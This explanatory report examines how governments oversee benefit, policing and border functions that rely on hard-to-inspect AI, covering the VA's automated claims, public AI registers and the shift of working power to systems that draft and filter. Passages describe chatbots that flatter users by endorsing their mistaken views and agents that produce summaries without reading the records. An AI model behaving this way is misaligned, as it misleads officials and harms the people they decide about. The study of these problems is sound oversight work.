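# Oversight of Government Functions That Depend on AI Systems That Are Hard to Inspect

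## What does it mean to oversee a government function that depends on AI?

A government function is a task carried out with public authority, such as paying benefits, collecting taxes, policing, controlling a border or writing rules. Governments have run parts of this work on computers since the 1960s. Many now also use artificial intelligence (AI), a loose name for software that does things people would otherwise do by judgement, such as reading a medical report or ranking tax returns by how suspicious they look. Overseeing a function means finding out what it does to people, judging whether that is lawful and sensible, and having some means of changing it.

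Overseeing a government function that depends on AI means examining the software and also how people commission it, build it and are affected by it. Officials choose what the software is for, legislators fund it, a company may build it, and someone receives a payment or a letter of refusal. Some systems are opaque, meaning that secrecy, lack of skill or the system's own complexity prevents an overseer from finding out how they work.

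### One claim in four steps

Suppose Joan Pell, a 54-year-old bus driver, injures her spine and applies for a disability benefit. Her claim goes through four steps, and any of them can involve AI.

The state first has to detect a need or a reason for suspicion. Joan usually does most of the work of showing a need by sending in a form. Software may then read the form and her doctors' letters and extract names, dates and diagnoses. The state can also search its own records. For example, a program that compares benefit files with tax records might find a month in which Joan drew both a wage and the benefit, which would be a reason for suspicion.

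Next it models her situation. A model here is a set of facts or numbers that stands in for Joan from then on, such as an estimate of how far she can still work or a probability that her claim is false. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) bases disability compensation on a number like this, the veteran's rating. Thomas (2026), in *VA Disability Benefits*, told Congress on behalf of its audit office that the rating represents the average loss of earning capacity for a disability of that severity.

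The next step is the decision to grant, refuse, or reduce the payment, or to ask for more evidence. Software may propose an outcome to an official or issue one without an official's involvement. Finally, the state acts on the decision by paying Joan, or by stopping her payments and recovering money it now thinks she owes.

An error made early tends to carry through to later steps. If a program misreads the date of Joan's injury, the wrong date enters the model, and an official who reads only a summary at the third step has no particular reason to doubt it. The last step also affects the first, since a debt on Joan's record may put her under suspicion next year.

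The VA can grant claims for one benefit, the monthly payment to survivors of veterans who died of a service-related cause, with no human involvement. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), the system scans documents such as death certificates, extracts data, applies fixed rules, authorises the payment and produces the letter. Claims that it cannot grant go to staff. The inspectors estimated that it made 8,100 decisions between September 2023 and August 2024, and the available evidence supported most of the grants. Yet at least 8,000 of the decisions or letters had some legal or procedural defect, often an incomplete summary of the evidence. At least 2 percent of the decisions led to improper payments, worth $2.7 million or more. A system can therefore usually reach the right decision and still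 fail to give people the explanation that the law requires.

### Five kinds of system

An overseer's options depend on how a system works, and people use "AI" for very different systems. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into five kinds.

The simplest kind of system is a set of written rules in software. A programmer writes a rule such as "if the applicant has paid contributions for five years and a doctor certifies the injury, grant the claim". The VA's survivor benefit runs on rules like this. Someone who reads code can in principle trace any result to the line that produced it, though this may be impractical when thousands of rules interact. Rules can also have effects that nobody intended. Rystrøm and colleagues describe a rule that refuses a benefit after six months of continuous unemployment, which may deny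 it to women on maternity leave.

To build a statistical risk score, analysts take past cases with known outcomes and a computer calculates a weight for each factor, so no person writes the rule. In logistic regression, a common method, the program multiplies each fact about a new case by its weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses logistic regression to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Auditors can look up which factors raise a score. They also have to ask about the past cases, because if investigators searched one neighbourhood harder than the rest, the weights will reflect that.

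A neural network also learns from examples, but it passes the data through many layers of arithmetic and may have millions of weights or far more. Agencies use such networks for recognising faces or reading medical images, where simpler methods do badly. A single weight means little by itself, and even experts learn little from reading the weights, so they rely on output testing, in which they feed in cases and study the answers.

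Large language models are neural networks that a developer has trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. They can then do many tasks when given instructions in ordinary language. Such a model could summarise Joan's 300-page medical file or draft the letter refusing her claim. It could also write out reasons for the refusal, but those reasons may not match what produced the result. The agency usually had no part in training the model and may know little about how it was trained. New York City's MyCity chatbot, built on models of this kind to advise businesses, wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips.

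An AI agent is typically a language model with tools that let it open files, query a database, change a record or send a message. It chooses each step based on the last. Estonia is rebuilding Bürokratt, a government chatbot that began as hand-written code, so that a language model can fetch information from state databases for a citizen. Someone has to be able to watch an agent while it works and interrupt it, because checking the final answer is not enough.

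Real systems mix these kinds, and official labels do not always make clear what a system is. Law Week Colorado's *AI at the VA* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs calls its claims tools "automation" or "bots", although they use techniques that specialists generally count as AI, and that safeguards and audits have applied unevenly as a result.

### From the counter to the design office

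Most laws leave somebody room to choose. Scholars of public administration call this discretion, and for much of the twentieth century, the officials who dealt with citizens in person held a good deal of it. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) traced how computers changed this discretion in two Dutch agencies.

One of them gave out student grants. Its officials once knew many of the students and decided case by case, sometimes for odd reasons. One department head saw a student arrive by car and concluded that the student could pay for his own education. Women sometimes got less than men on the grounds that they could sew their own clothes. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials in practice pressed a button to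 accept the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person assessed the case only if the student objected. From the mid-1990s students increasingly entered the data themselves, and the clerks' jobs began to disappear as well.

Speeding fines changed in the same way. A police officer used to stop the driver and might only give a warning, and prosecutors and judges could weigh the circumstances later. From 1990, a camera photographed the number plate and a central agency mailed a fixed fine. Under the new law, drivers who could prove that a road sign was missing no longer had a chance of a lower fine.

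Bovens and Zouridis saw real gains in this, because the software treated like cases alike and could not look out of the window to see who came by car. But they argued that discretion had moved to system designers, legal staff and IT experts, who now had to settle what a vague term meant for every case at once. In the student grants system, these staff turned the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court rejected their reading. For Joan, the equivalent might be a law that pays people who cannot do "suitable work". Whoever turns "suitable" into a list of job codes will never meet Joan, but may matter more to her claim than anyone she speaks to. At the VA, pension service staff wrote the rules for survivors' claims and the IT office put them into code, and a defect in such a rule recurs until someone finds it.

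The account is limited to large agencies that handle masses of similar cases under detailed "if this, then that" laws, and it leaves open whether teaching, nursing or policing would follow. A later study, *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), cites research in which front-line officials kept some freedom, partly through how they entered the facts. Ministers and senior managers also still hold the formal power to approve what the designers propose, though that power may have little effect in practice. In the Dutch child benefit and income tax systems the study examined, not even IT experts could separate the decision rules from the old software around them.

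Agents complicate oversight because some choices are now made while the software runs. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, put ten language models into simulated public-service offices, with budgets, staffing tables and pending reviews on file. Under open instructions such as "Do what you want", the agents read the records in 96.9 percent of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7 percent. When the instruction was to write a short summary of the files, 86 percent produced something, but only half read the records. These were mostly small or older models, well behind the best of late 2026, so the percentages will date. The problem for overseers will probably last longer, because a loosely worded instruction leaves the agent to make choices that neither the official who typed it nor the system's designer made.

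### Use and dependence

A government function depends on a system when the function could not continue at the same scale and quality without it. Joan's agency uses a program to check the spelling in its letters but doesn't depend on it, because the letters would be only a little worse without it. But if the agency has let go the staff who used to read medical files and then loses the program that replaced them, claims will pile up.

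A human signature on each decision does not settle which of these is the case. *AI Helps VA Decrease Claims Backlogs GAO Warns of Unintended Consequences*, in U.S. Medicine, quotes 2026 testimony in which a VA official assured Congress that a trained employee decides every disability claim. (Survivors' claims, which the software can grant alone, are a separate benefit.) But deciding is one of the quicker parts of the job. Paul Shute, who used to direct benefits automation at the VA, told The War Horse, a newsroom that covers the military, that about 86 percent of a claim's waiting time was spent gathering and interpreting the evidence and giving the veteran a decision. Automated tools now do much of the gathering. GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* reports that they helped the department process a record 3 million compensation and pension claims in fiscal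 year 2025. None of these officials said how many claims the staff could finish without the tools, so it is only a reasonable guess that the VA now depends on them.

The Dutch child benefit scheme is a clearer case. In 2014 the scheme had just under 2 million claimants, and computers made 77 percent of the decisions on applications. The results went to another agency, whose computers used them to prepare a means-tested supplement. Zouridis and colleagues note that a disruption in one such organisation can halt work in the next.

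It is harder for overseers to threaten to shut off an AI tool when a government function depends on it. If a court or a minister finds a serious fault in a tool that an agency uses but doesn't depend on, the agency can switch it off the same day. If the agency depends on the tool to make payments, switching it off delays money to the people whom oversight should protect.

### Who answers, and to whom

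In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than the word's frequent use as a vague term for good government. Consequences must be possible but need not follow every time, and they can come from someone other than the forum. An ombudsman, for example, might only make recommendations and leave it to parliament to apply pressure. Under this definition, publishing the source code of Joan's benefit system would not by itself make anyone accountable, because nobody would have to answer questions about it.

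In Joan's case, the actor is the benefits agency or one of its officials. Several forums could call that actor to account, and each needs something different.

A caseworker's superiors need to know what the caseworker and the software each did, and they need the authority to change both. A court needs someone to bring a case, a legal standard to apply, and a record of the evidence and reasons. Auditors and inspectors need access to files and systems, and the freedom to pick their own sample. Inspectors at the Department of Veterans Affairs had both, so they could look beyond the department's own quality checks. Those checks tested whether the software had extracted the data and followed its rules, but did little to test whether the claim had gone through a proper legal process.

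Legislatures control money and law, but they rely heavily on what agencies tell them. In 2022 Congress required the VA to explain how its modernisation plan would respect several principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end". The VA Office of Inspector General found that the plan did not fully explain that survivors' claims were already being processed from start to finish without a person. The press cannot compel anyone to disclose information, so it needs documents or people willing to talk. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) drew on VA employees who said that an automated tool makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits.

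Joan herself needs to know that a decision has been made, which facts it rests on, and whether software played a part in it. She also needs to be able to complain to someone who can change the result. Bovens doubted that clients and interest groups always count as a full accountability forum, because they often cannot pass judgement or impose consequences.

He also described a problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to what a large organisation does that an outsider struggles to tell who is responsible for what. Joan's refusal may owe something to a lawyer who defined a term, a programmer, a hospital that supplied a wrong date, a company that trained a model, and the official who signed. A forum can avoid this problem by holding the whole agency to account, as courts often do, but it still needs records to establish what happened. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate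 Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) points out that digital systems do not guarantee such records, and argues that gaps in responsibility come from design decisions and are not inevitable when AI is introduced. Someone has to decide, before Joan applies, that the system will record the facts it uses and the version of the rules or model it applies to them.

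## Where do governments use these systems, and how would an outsider know?

Joan Pell can't ask which facts a system used about her until she knows the system exists. Her agency might mention it in a letter. Otherwise she depends on a journalist, a court case or an AI register, which is a published list of the AI systems that public bodies use. Courts, legislators and reporters can use a register to work out what to ask about, though the register itself is not a forum in Bovens's sense. For that purpose, it has to be fairly complete and show what each system does to people.

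### The American inventory

US federal agencies list their uses of AI every year under rules from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The 2025 list has 3,611 uses. Agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact, meaning roughly that the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision with serious effects on someone's rights or safety. Agencies have legal duties for high-impact uses, such as testing and monitoring.

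AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tabulation built from OMB's own file, counts 41 reporting agencies. These are the six with the most uses, plus the Social Security Administration, which pays disability benefits:

| Agency | Uses reported | High-impact |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 |
| NASA | 425 | 1 |
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 |
| Energy | 340 | 29 |
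| Justice | 314 | 114 |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 |
| Social Security Administration | 33 | 9 |
| All agencies | 3,611 | 445 |

Science is the most common purpose, with 758 uses, followed by administration (424), information technology (394), law enforcement (285) and health (272). Only 56 uses fall under benefits processing, the category closest to Joan's claim. Nearly half of the law enforcement uses are high-impact. Agencies left the purpose blank for many entries. Only 1,040 of the 3,611 uses were fully in operation, and most of the others were pilots or still in development.

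The number of listed uses is a poor guide to the number of people affected, because one entry can cover a tool in a single office or one that handles every claim in the country. A tool's purpose can also be hard to judge from its label. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* describes two tools at the Administration for Children and Families that look for grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes. An agency could reasonably label such a tool administrative, but a charity that loses its grant would probably disagree.

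Growth figures need similar care. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, puts the 2025 total 69 percent above the 2024 total and at five times the 2023 total. NASA alone went from 18 uses to 425, which its spokeswoman told FedScoop came from a change in reporting, not any major change in use. Only some offices listed ordinary statistical programming languages as AI. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives growth of 105 percent because it starts from a smaller 2024 total. Use is very likely rising, since the government would have added about 1,000 entries even without NASA, but these lists don't show how fast.

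### Who decides what is high-impact

Agencies decide which of their own AI uses to label high-impact. Under the Biden administration's rules, a use needed extra safeguards if it controlled or significantly influenced an outcome. The Trump administration changed the test to whether the AI was a "principal basis" for the outcome, which Valerie Wirtschafter, who carried out the Brookings analysis, called extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier rules, argued that the new test is also hard to apply. AI usually informs a person who then decides, so it is much easier to say whether the AI was part of the process than whose contribution was the main one.

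The 2025 list partly supports her view. Immigration and Customs Enforcement marked uses as not high-impact when the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, marked similar uses as high-impact while noting that staff did not act on the output alone. Across the government, agencies presumed 110 uses to be high-impact and then decided that they were not. But of the entries in the old risk categories that Brookings could match across the two years, 85 percent kept an equivalent label. Agencies downgraded 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice.

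Labeling a use high-impact is supposed to make an agency disclose more about it, but the entries for more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about managing risk. AI Analytics found an established appeal process in only 16 of the 445 high-impact entries. That figure makes the situation look worse than it is, because the 445 include uses not yet in operation, for which agencies do not have to answer the question about appeals.

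### Britain's shorter list

In Britain, public bodies fill in a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard for each tool, and the government publishes the completed records instead of a single inventory. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires a record from central government when a tool deals directly with the public or significantly influences a decision that affects them. Sorting and scoring count as influence. A program that only put a person's claim in the "needs checking" pile would therefore need a record, whereas an American agency could argue that the program was not the principal basis for any decision.

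The number of records started low but has grown quickly. There were 59 in May 2025, according to *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), a post on the official Data in government blog. By April 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* listed 136 by August, from 73 public bodies. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most British benefits, had published six.

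The American and British lists count different things, so the 27-fold difference in their length does not measure the difference in how much AI the two governments use. The American list includes NASA's research projects and systems that agencies have retired or not yet launched. The British rule excludes a civil servant's use of a chatbot to summarise a meeting. It also excludes models that forecast demand for a service, because these do not decide about individuals, although a forecast that is too low could still leave Joan waiting months for an assessor. Local councils and police forces may publish records but do not have to. British departments met a target to publish, by the end of 2025, a record of every qualifying tool they had identified by that March, but the target could not cover tools they had failed to identify.

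Australia relies on a statement from each agency about its use of AI in general. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Industry, Science and Resources* reproduces one in which the department says it does not use AI without human oversight to make decisions affecting people. This may well be true, but an assurance about a whole department doesn't identify a particular system for an outsider to ask about.

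### What Canada's register leaves out

Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) studied all 409 systems in it. They counted simple attributes, such as who uses each system and who built it. They also read every entry against an existing framework for algorithms in government, which covers the algorithm's data and outputs, the office's resources, training and law, and the judgement of the staff. One author first coded the recurring themes in the entries, then all four discussed and revised the codes. They treated a topic that entries regularly left out as a finding.

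The register is informative about tools and their developers. Government employees are the intended users of 86 percent of the systems. About 43 percent of the systems came from in-house teams and 38 percent from outside vendors, including 46 systems from Microsoft. Shorter backlogs and faster work are commonly listed as expected benefits. But almost a quarter of entries do not specify the data used, and entries seldom explain how staff learn to interpret an output or what happens when they disagree with it. Many also do not mention error. In the entry for a tool that checks identity documents for social insurance numbers, the emphasis is on near-real-time results "when certain criteria are met", though a blurred photograph or a new kind of forgery could presumably defeat the tool.

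Das and colleagues conclude that the register presents AI as reliable equipment rather than as a source of decisions that people might want to contest. Their evidence is uneven, because they give percentages for users and developers but not for how many entries omit training or uncertainty, and they did not measure how often separate coders would agree. They also studied only descriptions, so a department with excellent training might not have mentioned it. Even so, their criticism of the register's design holds whatever departments do in private. Officials mostly supply what they are asked for, so if the government wants outsiders to learn how staff handle errors, it has to ask for that on the form.

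The register can also omit whole systems. It lists only 42 of the more than 200 organisations in the federal government. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada processes visa and permit applications with a tool called Chinook, which lawyers and researchers have criticised for years, but no entry has that name. The department may have listed it under another name or decided that it falls outside the definition of AI, and an outsider cannot tell which. Canadians know about Chinook because people outside government documented it. Researchers at Western University also keep an independent register, and Das and colleagues cite a finding that only 4 percent of the 303 automated tools in it had a published government assessment.

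### Most countries require no disclosure

Few countries disclose as much as these three. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) compared 135 countries using a survey that local researchers completed from public evidence. Only 18 percent, or about 24 countries, required the government to disclose its own algorithmic systems, the lowest figure for any policy the index measured. More countries, 58 percent, had some policy on AI transparency in general.

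Even the 18 percent figure probably overstates what people can find out, because it counts countries that have a requirement, and departments can ignore it. The evidence stops at September 2025, so later laws are missing. The best examples are fairly specific. Colombia adopted a directive in 2025 that makes public bodies publish a system's purpose, data and developer, with stricter duties for high-impact systems. The Netherlands keeps a central register of government algorithms and has a law on access to public information.

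The same researchers found credible evidence that governments in 35 countries had used AI in ways the researchers class as an unacceptable risk. More than half of these cases involved mass biometric surveillance, such as scanning the faces of crowds. Governments also keep surveillance off their lists more often than any other kind of work.

### Police, defence and intelligence

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. Other agencies leave out any AI that is part of a national security system. The public list does not show how much AI is left out, even as a total.

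The federal inventory of AI uses covers federal police work, but incompletely. The Federal Bureau of Investigation reported 50 uses in 2025, up from 19, and nine were high-impact, including facial recognition. FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reports that the Department of Justice described its inventory as incomplete because legal restrictions prevented it from sharing some information. The federal inventory does not cover state and local police.

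Britain and Canada set different limits on what they disclose. The British rule covers the Ministry of Defence and the Home Office, but not bodies outside the Freedom of Information Act, such as the intelligence services. A department may withhold information it could refuse to release under that act, but under the policy it should try a vaguer description first. It should omit the whole record only if it could not admit that the tool exists. Canada's register includes systems from National Defence and the border agency.

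Some secrecy is justified, because a smuggler who knows which factors a customs model uses can evade it. But this is a stronger reason to hide the factors and thresholds than to hide the fact that customs officers use a model. OMB's rules partly reflect this distinction, since they require civilian agencies to withhold only the sensitive details and forbid withholding information to avoid embarrassment. The British and Canadian lists suggest that a defence ministry can publish some information under a similar rule.

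### One system for each step

The lists are abstract, so it helps to look at one current system at each of the four steps in Joan's claim and see whether the AI advises on the outcome or determines it.

The Canada Border Services Agency uses a system called Fuzzy Search, or SSAName3, to detect suspicious travellers and goods. It compares names across 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register, and produces a ranked list of possible matches. The system is nominally advisory because it only identifies who deserves attention. Das and colleagues found almost nothing in the register about how officers review a match, so a flag might be only a suggestion, or it might trigger a compulsory check.

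The US Department of Justice uses a tool called PATTERN to estimate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. Brookings says the score is linked to eligibility for early release. If eligibility depends on the score, the tool comes close to determining it, even if officials handle everything else. Two offices in the department list what appears to be the same tool, one as high-impact and the other as not high-impact.

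At the decision step, lawyers at Canada's Department of Justice have language-model tools for legal research and drafting, some of which are still pilots. These tools advise, since a lawyer chooses what to keep. The VA's rule-based system for survivors' claims, by contrast, determines the outcome whenever it grants a claim. A language model that drafts a regulation or a refusal letter could be hard to find on the American list, because OMB allows agencies to report "first drafts of documents" as one item for the whole agency unless the use is high-impact. An official who edits the draft can also say that their own judgement was the principal basis for the decision.

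The final step is carrying out a decision. In December 2024 the UK government announced a record for a Foreign Office tool that gets information more quickly to Britons who need help abroad. The tool does not decide anyone's rights. An agent that acts by itself is harder to identify. The VA lists a high-impact use named "AI Behavioral Anomaly Detection w/ Automated Enforcement", with software from Forescout, a network security company. The name suggests that the software can act against a suspicious device without waiting for approval, and so determine what happens. But the name is weak evidence of this, and it does not establish that the software is the kind of agent Estonia plans for Bürokratt.

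The Government of Ontario's *AI use cases in the OPS* (2025) has a yes-or-no column for whether each system is autonomous and another for which decisions the AI makes and where people oversee it, so an outsider should not have to guess these things from a system's title. This is close to what Joan would want to know. However, the Government of Ontario's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) use cases in the Ontario Public Service* excludes systems that follow set rules without learning, which would probably leave out a system like the VA's for survivors' claims.

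### Lists of uses are not lists of dependencies

OMB's form has fields for a system's purpose, expected benefits, supplier, data and start date, but none for whether the agency could do the work without the system. For high-impact uses, it has a question about a "fail-safe" against significant harm. An agency could answer yes because the software shuts down safely, even if no one is left who can process claims by hand. Ontario's columns also don't cover whether the work could be done without the system.

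Many Canadian departments say in their entries that a system is there to manage a backlog. This may mean that they lack the staff to manage without it, or only that they want to work faster. Wide use is no better as evidence of dependence. A White House official said that more than three-quarters of the major US agencies had given a chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025, but most of those employees could presumably still do their work without it.

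American waivers may be more revealing. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a high-impact use if complying would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and the agency must publish a summary of its reasons. A waiver on that ground is close to an admission that the agency cannot easily pause the system. Waivers are still indirect evidence, and they would not cover systems that an agency depends on but has not classed as high-impact.

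None of these lists shows that a government function could not run without its AI. To show that, a register would have to record how many cases go through the system each month, how many the remaining staff could handle, and when the office last tried working without it. Joan's agency could supply the first from its own logs, but it might have to switch the system off for a day to supply the other two.

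## Is AI a tool the state uses, or the means by which it sees and decides?

Several scholars argue that AI is becoming the means by which officials find out about people and decide what to do about them. This is a stronger claim than that agencies depend on AI. Joan Pell's benefits agency couldn't work without electricity, but electricity doesn't affect whether the staff think she can still drive a bus. If the scholars are right, officials who learn about Joan through a faulty system may have no other source of information that would reveal the fault.

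### How a state reads its people

The argument starts with *Seeing Like a State* (1998), in which the political scientist James C. Scott asked how distant rulers learned about the people they taxed and conscripted. Villagers knew who farmed which field and who owed whom a share of the harvest, but a tax office in the capital couldn't use such local knowledge. States therefore counted people in censuses, pressed them to take fixed surnames, and mapped the land so that each plot had an owner the office could bill. Scott called the result legibility, meaning how easily a state can read its population and territory.

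A census or land map is useful at a distance because it leaves out most details. Suppose three families use a field in different seasons, but the map can record only one owner. Once courts and tax collectors act on the map, that owner gains rights that the other two families lose, and the village changes to fit the record. Twentieth-century planners went further, designing whole cities to be orderly. Fourcade and Gordon (2020), in *Learning Like a State*, recall Scott's examples of Brasília and Chandigarh, where planners laid out regular streets and put homes, shops and leisure in separate districts. Their plans excluded dark alleys of unnumbered shops, which officials would have struggled even to count.

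Statistics added averages and trends. In a government survey, Joan appears as a row with an age, an occupation and a mark under "disabled". The columns are crude, but somebody chose them, and Joan can object to the choice. A patients' group could campaign for a separate category for spinal injuries, because anyone can see that the form lacks one.

### From categories to patterns

In *Artificial intelligence and the state* (2025), Törnberg, Söderström and colleagues argue that neural networks change the kind of knowledge a state has. They describe shifts from variables to patterns, from rules to associations, and from surveys to sensors.

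Analysts define variables such as income in advance, but a neural network finds whatever combinations of data help it predict, and nobody has to name them. In one pilot programme, city health inspectors worked with Google to choose which restaurants to visit based on residents' searches for symptoms of food poisoning. As Fourcade and Gordon note, a city can do this and also take the usual approach of setting hygiene rules for every kitchen, though the searches only help once people feel ill. Törnberg and colleagues worry about the political effect. Citizens can argue over how the state uses race when race is a column in a table, but when a network has picked up a blend of signals that happens to track race, there is no column to delete and no stated choice to oppose. Törnberg and colleagues go too far in concluding that people cannot then make such categories a subject of politics. An auditor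 who knows which group each person belongs to can still compare results between groups, and people could argue over any large gap.

Some AI systems reach results through associations learned from data instead of written rules. Amazon once trained a hiring tool on past applications. The data left out applicants' gender, but the tool inferred it from subtle cues and rejected women. Spain's public employment service uses an AI-based system to calculate unemployment benefits and allocate interviews, job offers and training courses. A jobseeker who misses out on a course under a written rule can ask which condition they failed to meet, but if the decision rests on a learned association, the only accurate answer may be that they resemble people who did badly in the past.

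Sensors collect data continuously, often without anyone noticing, whereas a survey happens at a set time and people know what they answered. European border officials scan the fingerprints of arriving migrants into a shared database, Eurodac, which lets governments trace where those people go next. Danish authorities introduced a system that reads number plates to fine drivers who break local emission rules, and then gradually found further uses for it.

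Törnberg and colleagues present statistics and AI as ideal types, simplified to make them easier to compare, and accept that governments mix the two. They also expect slow progress. In the Norwegian tax administration, existing laws, organisational structures and data formats made AI hard to introduce. They predict that bolder uses will start where governments tolerate more risk, such as borders and policing, and may spread quickly in a crisis. Their theory is mainly about neural networks, whereas many benefit systems, such as the VA's for survivors' claims, run on written rules or simple scores. For now, the three moves probably describe a border agency better than they describe an office like Joan's.

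### Steering by data and by simulation

Fourcade and Gordon call the emerging form of government the "dataist state", after "dataism", the writer Yuval Noah Harari's term for the belief that the universe consists of data flows. Whereas Scott's planners fixed their categories first and made the city fit them, officials in a dataist state collect all the data they can and let the categories emerge from it. They watch indicators, react to what they expect in the near future, and tend to look for the cause of a problem in individual behaviour.

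Officials who rely on data can act only on what the data include. Italian tax officials tried an "income meter" that compared people's recorded spending with the income they declared. It might catch a shopkeeper who hides cash, but it would miss a billionaire who keeps money in offshore trusts and spends less than he declares. An audit could find every flag accurate and still overlook this problem. Fourcade and Gordon therefore distinguish between holding a state to account for what it concludes from its data and for which data it collects. Their evidence for a wholesale change is weaker. Some of their best examples are pilots, and one, a sensor-filled district that a Google affiliate planned for Toronto, never went ahead.

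Policymaking could change as well. In 1959 the political economist Charles Lindblom argued that officials can't foresee all the effects of a policy, so they change one thing, see what goes wrong, and adjust. He called this muddling through. *Modeling Through* (Calo, 2022) asks whether officials could now simulate a policy before adopting it. In agent-based modelling, a programmer creates many artificial individuals that follow simple rules and observes what happens when they interact. Planners have used it for traffic lights and parking fees. Researchers at the University of Washington simulated false stories spreading on Twitter and tested remedies such as removing posts and banning accounts. Few remedies did much alone, but a combination cut the spread by as much as half.

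A ministry might similarly try a stricter disability test on a million simulated claimants before applying it to Joan. This is attractive because muddling through also harms people, who suffer the unintended effects before officials discover them. But someone has to decide what the simulation includes. If it counts savings and returns to work but not the hours Joan's daughter spends caring for her, a policy that shifts care onto families will look cheap. A computer can narrow the options to those where improving one goal would worsen another, but an official still has to choose among them, and a precise-looking forecast can make that choice seem technical.

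Calo wrote in 2022 that US agencies were "not quite yet" working this way. Even their cost-benefit analyses seemed to use nothing more advanced than a spreadsheet. He also places the new methods on a continuum with older statistics. If agencies adopt simulation, public registers may not list it, just as Britain's register already omits demand forecasts.

### Who governs when the official only signs

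*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how control could move from officials to AI without any change in the law. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to make a decision, from working power, the practical capacity to shape that decision.

When an official has more to read than time allows, someone or something else must select the documents, summarise them and draft a decision. Checking that work properly would mean repeating it, which would defeat the purpose of delegating it. Suppose Joan's file has 300 pages, a careful reader needs two minutes a page, and the official has 45 minutes for each claim. Reading everything would take ten hours, so the official can check about 22 pages and then signs for all 300. The verification gap is the difference between what an official signs and what the official could check. When the gap is wide, approving takes much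 less time than checking, and a sensible official under pressure approves most of what arrives. The official remains answerable for the decision, but practical power over it has moved to whoever or whatever selected the documents, wrote the draft and set the measure of good work.

Niu illustrates this with three episodes from imperial China, each with a modern counterpart.

In the Qin episode, the chancellor, Zhao Gao, brought a deer to court and told the emperor it was a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the officials present. Some agreed with Zhao Gao, some kept quiet, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later prosecuted those who had told the truth, and after that nobody dared to contradict him. The modern counterpart is a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear. Developers often train a chatbot by having people compare answers, building a second model that predicts which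 answers people prefer, and adjusting the chatbot to score well on it. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot will learn to agree. Niu cites experiments from 2023 in which language models endorsed users' mistaken views. An official who asks a chatbot why Joan's claim looks fraudulent may therefore get a list of reasons even if nothing about the claim suggests fraud.

After a rebellion, Tang emperors wanted faster military communications, so they sent messages through court eunuchs instead of the civil service. The eunuchs started as messengers but came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. This let them influence his decisions without forging anything, because a report of famine could not affect his approval of a campaign if it reached him after he had given it.

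The modern counterpart is retrieval, in which a search program picks the documents that a language model uses for its answer. The program converts the question and every passage on file into lists of numbers, or vectors. It then scores each passage by cosine similarity:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the vector for the question and d the vector for a passage. The score is close to 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction, which tends to happen when the texts are about similar things. The program might pass only the ten highest-scoring passages to the model. If an official asks whether Joan can do seated work, the top ten may all be letters about how long she can sit. A pharmacist's note that her painkillers make her drowsy might come eleventh, because it mentions neither sitting nor work. The official would read a fluent summary with no sign that the note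 exists.

In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor, founder of the Ming dynasty, abolished the post of chief minister to hold all executive power himself, which left him with far more paperwork than he could handle. A body of secretaries, the Cabinet, came to attach a slip with a proposed reply to each document. The emperor could approve the slip in red ink or write something else, but according to the dynasty's official history, "whatever the Cabinet proposes, the Emperor approves". An AI draft of Joan's refusal puts an official in much the same position. Approving it might take one click, while rejecting it means going through her file and writing a new decision. Approving it is also safer for the official, who would be fully responsible for wrongly overriding the system but could defend a wrong approval by pointing to the system's good record.

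The choice of how to measure success can also shift power. Niu describes a health programme in which software ranked patients by their likely medical costs, as a stand-in for how ill they were. The software gave sicker Black patients too low a priority, and the problem stayed largely hidden until outside researchers audited the software. Staff could have followed every ranking without learning that the rankings measured the wrong thing.

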